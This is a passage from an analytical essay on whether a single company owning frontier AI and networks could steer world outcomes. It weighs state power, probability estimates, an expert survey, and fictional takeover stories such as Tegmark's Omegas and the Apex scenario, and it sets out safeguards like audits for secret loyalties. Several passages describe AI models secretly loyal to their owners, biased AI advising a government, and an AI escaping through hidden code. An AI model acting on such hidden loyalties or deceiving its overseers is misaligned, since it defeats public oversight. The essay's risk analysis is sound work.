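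Walt argues that states last longer than companies. This is true of most companies, but a company can do a lot of damage before it ends. The British state outlasted the East India Company, but by then the company had ruled much of India for a century.

### Companies as extensions of their home state

Another view is that companies such as SpaceX and Google mainly extend US power. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows US authorities to demand data that American companies store abroad. US export controls can limit foreign AI developers' access to the chips they need. US sanctions caused the International Criminal Court's prosecutor to lose his Microsoft email account, and the company had to deal with the consequences.

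The home state can also win concessions that its companies could not win alone. American technology companies lobbied for years against Canada's planned 3% tax on digital services, but the Canadian government went ahead. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax. Two days later, the day before the companies' first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal it. Canada gave way because it needed to sell goods to the United States, and nobody had to threaten to withdraw a search engine or a cloud service.

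A state that wins against an American company may still face pressure from the American government, as Brazil did. In July 2025 Trump imposed an extra 40% tariff on many Brazilian goods, bringing the total to 50%. He objected mainly to the prosecution of his ally Jair Bolsonaro, but also cited Brazilian orders to American social media companies. The United States sanctioned Moraes the same day, then lifted the sanctions in December. Bolsonaro still went to prison, so even the American government could not reliably control the outcome in a large host state.

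Ukraine and other host states that want independence need a supplier from a different home state. Host states can also retaliate against a company's home government by targeting the company. After Trump imposed tariffs on Canada, Ontario cancelled a $100 million Starlink contract.

Taiwan also has to consider whether a third government, China's, could influence Starlink. Taiwan wants satellite links in case China cuts its undersea cables, and in July 2026 its lawmakers changed the telecoms rules in a way that could let Starlink in. But Musk's car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai, and Keith reports that critics fear Beijing could use it to put pressure on him. A host state might therefore be unable to tell whether a company's decisions reflect the wishes of the company's home state, its owner or another host state.

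This third view explains the Canadian case well but the Anthropic case badly, because a company that simply extended its government's power would have accepted the Pentagon's terms. American chip companies have also lobbied for years against export controls because they want to sell to China. The view fits best when the government and the company want the same thing, as they did in Guatemala.

### Where state power runs out

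States hesitate to use their strongest powers against companies they rely on. The Pentagon kept using Claude for seven months after calling it a danger to national security, and the US government decided in 2025 that it couldn't cancel most of SpaceX's contracts. China could remove Jack Ma because Ant's staff kept the payment system working without him. An AI company's owner would be harder to remove if few people understood its systems, or if those systems were secretly loyal to him.

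Courts protect companies more in some countries than in others. American judges stopped Truman's seizure of the steel mills and Trump's wider campaign against Anthropic. This protection is valuable because a president who could destroy any company that criticised him would be dangerous too. It also lets a company keep growing while it appeals. Courts give companies less protection when national security is at stake, as the Washington court showed, but officials first have to persuade judges that the danger is real.

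Governments may also choose not to act. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei and Musk, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, and Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation does not necessarily explain the accord, because Trump also believed AI investment was good for economic growth.

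A change of government can undo a restriction before it has much effect. According to Chesterman, the Biden administration adopted export controls on the parameters of some advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, while keeping controls on advanced chips.

The measures that require the most legal work may be too slow. The Google search case took almost five years to reach a decision on Chrome. If a company's lead in AI became decisive within months, an antitrust case would still be in its early stages.

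Officials could act much faster by cutting a data centre's power or sending in the police. They would first need to know that the company was dangerous, but the pre-release testing of new models that Chesterman describes was voluntary, and its results were measured against classified benchmarks. Even with good evidence, they might hesitate, because shutting down the data centre could also cut off the hospitals, banks and army units that relied on it.

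## The conditions taken together, and safeguards against them

A government that hesitates to shut down a data centre gives the company more time, but no control over other states. To steer world outcomes, a company would need most of these conditions to hold at the same time:

1. It has a lead in AI that lasts long enough to be useful.
2. Many states need its services and can't soon replace them.
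3. Its home state is unwilling or unable to stop it.
4. One person or a small, united group controls the company and its AI.
5. Rivals, other states and the public get too little warning to combine against it.

### Which conditions can replace one another

A lead in AI can partly substitute for irreplaceable services, and vice versa. A company far ahead in AI could withhold defences that nobody else could supply, even if it owned no satellites, while ordinary AI would be enough for a company to pressure governments if it ran an irreplaceable network. But changes to Starlink's settings hurt both armies in Ukraine without making either government accept a peace deal, so irreplaceable services alone mainly help a company block what others are trying to do. A long lead in AI might also provide the weapons, plans and persuasion needed to direct events.

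The company's home state must fail to act, unless the company's lead is so large that it could defeat that state. The company must also be united, because directors or engineers who disagreed could expose a plan or refuse to carry it out. SpaceX comes close to meeting this condition, since Musk controls the votes. But the head of a company also has to control its AI. 80,000 Hours points out that people who want power may hesitate to use AI they don't trust, in case it turns on them.

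Taking opponents by surprise helps a company only while they could still defeat it by joining forces. Against a company with a modest lead, a year's warning would let other governments pool their money, block its sales and fund its rivals. If the lead were overwhelming, the warning might make no difference.

### Five conditions at 50% each

Suppose each condition has a 50% chance of holding and none affects the others. The chance that all five hold is:

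0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

The 50% figure is invented for illustration, not a forecast. If each condition had a 20% probability instead, the combined probability would be 0.03%. In the next table, each condition still has an overall probability of 50%, and only the relationships between the conditions change.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of steering |
|---|---|---|
| All five are necessary and independent | 0.5⁵ | 3% |
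| Either a lead or irreplaceable services will do, and the other three are necessary | 0.75 × 0.5³ | 9% |
| All five are necessary, and a lead makes the other four likelier | 0.5 × 0.8⁴ | 20% |
| The same, but a lead makes the home state more likely to act | 0.5 × 0.8³ × 0.2 | 5% |

In the 20% row, each of the other four conditions has an 80% chance of holding if the company has a lead and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A lead could raise these chances by making the company's AI harder to replace, its employees less necessary and events too fast for governments to follow. But a lead might also frighten the home state into acting. The last row assumes it does, and the total falls to 5%.

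A sceptic can also get a low number by splitting the conditions more finely. Suppose the home state fails to act only if the president, Congress and the courts all fail, and each has a 50% chance of failing. The total then drops from 3% to 0.8% without any new evidence. But a president and a Congress that relied on the same company's AI would probably fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which is about much worse disasters, warns that failures may be correlated if essential institutions depend on shared models. It also calls for a separate argument for each step, because evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the others.

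### What owning both networks and AI adds

A company that owned both a large network and frontier AI could link several of these conditions. The simplest link is money, since Starlink's revenue could let SpaceX keep a better model to itself instead of selling it. The home state would also have more to lose by breaking with the company. The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude, but its communications kept working in the meantime. If one company had supplied both the AI and the satellite links, the Pentagon would have had to replace both at once. A network owner might also learn of opposition early by seeing which ministries had suddenly started contacting its rivals.

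Owning satellites or cables would not help an AI company improve its AI faster. Its customers can already reach its chatbot over other companies' networks, and it would still need TSMC's chips.

Owning a network can make some of the conditions less likely to be met. A company can train a model in secret, but it can't hide its satellites from astronomers, and it needs a licence in every country where it sells internet access. Governments also have more to seize when a company owns a network, as Brazil showed when it froze Starlink's bank accounts over fines owed by X.

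### The Omegas and Apex

Tegmark's *Life 3.0* opens with a story, reprinted in Nautilus as *The Last Invention of Man*, about a company that takes over the world without owning a communications network. A secret team inside the company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus that is especially good at programming AI. They launch it one morning, and by nightfall it has improved itself enough to earn money doing small online jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk under invented names. The team doubles its money every eight hours until it is earning about $1 million a day.

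The Omegas then use Prometheus to make animated series, which they sell cheaply through a new media company. They avoid computer games, a larger market, because Prometheus might hide code in a game and escape onto the internet. Within three months the media company earns over $100 million a day. The Omegas spend the profits on data centres, inventions and robot makers, and hide their ownership behind shell companies.

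The Omegas also start free news channels, with a separate one for each side in divided countries. About two years after Prometheus's launch, once viewers trust the channels, the Omegas begin using them to persuade. Parties that favour tax cuts, smaller armies and open borders win landslides in one country after another. As national budgets shrink, an alliance of Omega companies effectively becomes a world government.

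The persuasion is more plausible than it looks, because the Omegas give voters good reasons to support them. The poorest half of the world had earned only about 4% of global income, so the companies can make billions of people better off with a modest part of their profits. In the story, the plan depends most on concealment. For years, no employee, tax authority or spy agency proves that one group owns the media, the data centres and the robot makers, and no rival with comparable AI appears. Some people suspect that the media company has powerful AI, but a disinformation campaign largely counters their suspicions. The Omegas' chief executive had warned them that governments would do almost anything to stop them. Secrecy keeps the home state and everyone else from acting, so one convincing leak could end the plan.

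Apex AI, by contrast, gains power openly, inside the council that runs American AI. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president fails to block Apex's merger with Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's models run on Apex's technology, and they predict collapse if he blocks the merger. Citizens who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear persuasive arguments for it, usually from weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models.

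Apex's three seats out of nine can't win a vote on the council. The most important step is the government letting Apex supply the systems that judge Apex's own proposals, when nobody else has AI good enough to notice their bias. The government could avoid this by buying from several companies while Apex's rivals are still only months behind. The scenario also assumes that the American economy triples by 2035, which would take about 20% growth a year if counted from 2029. In the survey of economists, the median forecast for annual growth under very rapid AI progress was 3.5%.

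| Condition | The Omegas | Apex |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting lead | Years, with no rival in sight | Months at first |
| Services that states can't replace | Few at first, then schools, health care and jobs | Security, analysis and advice for the council |
| A home state that doesn't act | It doesn't know | It wants to beat China |
| United control | A hand-picked team that never leaks | Executives whose AI drafts and judges proposals |
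| Too little warning | Shell companies and cover stories | Apex's and Paradox's AI filters the news |

Neither the Omegas nor Apex owns a cable or a satellite. The Omegas rent Amazon's cloud until they have their own data centres, and Apex influences what people learn by supplying the AI that selects it. Satellites would not have helped the Omegas keep their secret or made Apex's bias harder to detect.

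### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including centralisation of power. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

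For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

On average, the experts gave centralisation of power an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and an 11% chance if they took practical, cost-effective measures. The 95% confidence interval for the 18% average was 12.1% to 24.8%. Experts expected these measures to reduce the chance of catastrophic harm from racing between developers by more, from 17% to 7%. One expert called centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that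 develop AI are often best placed to benefit from it. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included centralisation of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

None of these figures estimates the chance that one company will steer world outcomes. The category covers power gained by any group and unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert who mainly feared inequality could have given it a high score. The financial threshold is also low for this purpose, since $100 billion is less than 0.1% of annual world output. Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than most, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

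### Safeguards in force and proposed

The table matches each safeguard to the condition it would mainly weaken, with its status in early December 2026.

| Safeguard | Condition it would weaken | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sale of any model a company uses internally | A lasting lead | Proposed |
| Models that obey the law rather than the company | United control | Proposed as a legal duty |
| Audits for secret loyalties | United control | Experiments and proposals |
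| Several AI suppliers for government | Irreplaceable services | Partly in practice in the US |
| Equal treatment by networks | Irreplaceable services | EU rules for internet traffic; a US court struck down similar ones |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | Too little warning | Voluntary, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| California's AI law | Too little warning | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's AI law | Too little warning | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027 |
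| Illinois's AI law | Too little warning | Enacted; starts 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

None of these safeguards would force an unwilling home state to act, though several would give its legislature and public more information.

In her Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. Rivals could then use the leader's best AI in their own research, so a lead of a few months would be less likely to grow. A company could evade a simple version of this rule by charging a very high price or selling very little computing time. The rule would also let criminals immediately buy models that are good at breaking into computers. Forethought suggests sharing strong cyber abilities first with people who protect critical systems, and sharing planning abilities widely from the start.

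Cotra also proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would have to stop the chief executive from secretly training them to do something else. This would make it harder for a company to commit crimes, but it could still gain a lot of power legally, for example by lobbying or by refusing to renew a contract. Even giving a model a secret loyalty might be legal, so Forethought wants developers to forbid it separately. A model used in many countries would also need a rule for whose law to follow when the home state and a host state disagreed. Cotra notes that an outsider would have to check compliance with both proposals.

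Auditors looking for secret loyalties need far more access than a customer has. Forethought says they should ideally see the model's parameters, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code. It also suggests that developers record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from its parameters that changes if anyone alters them. A ministry could then confirm that it was running the model the auditors had examined, though the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty they had missed.

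Audit methods are still at an early stage. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 test models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, for comparing auditing tools. In its tests, an AI investigator did not always make good use of a tool that could point it towards the right answer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors miss these loyalties if they can only question the model.

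Governments also have to decide who does the auditing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that every American institution now able to evaluate frontier models for the government belongs to the executive branch. Officials there could use their access to influence a model as well as check it. The article proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, possibly within the Government Accountability Office.

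Buying from several suppliers makes each one easier to replace, but the suppliers may share a weakness. If three weapons makers use the same company's AI to design their systems, that AI could put the same secret loyalty into all of those systems. Forethought therefore recommends that the AI used in design also come from several companies.

Rules on equal treatment could limit a network operator's power over individual customers. A 2015 EU regulation requires internet providers to treat traffic equally, but a US appeals court struck down similar FCC rules in January 2025. Such rules mainly stop providers from favouring some websites and apps over others. A wider duty to treat customers equally might have protected Ukraine from the October 2026 limits on its drones. But it would have needed an exception to let SpaceX block terminals that Russian troops were using, as it did in February 2026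 to help Ukraine.

Evaluators who work inside a company could notice a growing lead before the public does. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November. Both companies allow this voluntarily and can remove some confidential material from what the evaluators publish.

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws already in force. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its most relevant rule, described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), requires large developers to send a state agency their assessments of catastrophic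 risk from using models internally, out of public view. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from the frameworks they publish, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes.

New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois will be the only one of the three states to require yearly independent audits of large developers, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together form a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. The Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws could still weaken them.

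SB 53, as reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by physical harm, with a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A company that controlled a government through biased advice might never injure anyone or damage property, so it could have nothing to report under this definition.

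### Could one dominant company be safer?

One objection to these safeguards is that several equal competitors might be more dangerous than one leader. 80,000 Hours sets out this argument without accepting it. A developer with no rivals could spend longer making its AI safe. If only one company had AI that could help design biological weapons, fewer people could misuse it. Cotra partly agrees, because companies in a close race have less time for safety work.

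These benefits would arrive only after one company had won. Until then, the prospect of so much power would give every competitor a stronger reason to take risks. 80,000 Hours adds that regulation, international agreements and better safety methods could reduce the same dangers without a monopoly. Audits would also help, because they can reveal an AI's hidden aims, whether it acquired them by accident or someone put them there deliberately. Forethought advises governments against merging all AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, partly because no outside AI would be good enough to check the project's work.

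Better security inside AI companies makes a model harder to steal, so the leader stays ahead for longer, but it also makes it harder for an insider to give the model a secret loyalty. 80,000 Hours expects security to reduce concentration of power overall, though nobody has measured the two effects.

Safeguards can also shift power from companies to governments. A company would find it harder to dominate officials who could inspect every model and approve every large research project, but those officials could use the same powers to help their own party. Nationalisation would shift the most power to the government. Forethought prefers contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon had limits of this kind, and the government tried to punish the company for keeping them.

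Finally, a company could steer world outcomes without causing a catastrophe. AI might make nearly everyone rich, and rulers who were sure of keeping power would have less reason to silence their critics. Some rulers might want to improve the world, as the Omegas seem to. 80,000 Hours finds these arguments plausible but not very convincing, because people willing to seize power often have other bad traits, and rulers who can't lose power have no need to keep their promises.

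Much depends on whether people could take the power back. Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of human control as permanent only when no realistic way of reversing it remains, so handing decisions to someone else doesn't count by itself. Near the end of Tegmark's story, most voters tell pollsters their lives are improving. If they later changed their minds about the Omegas' alliance, their national governments would have too little money left to replace it.
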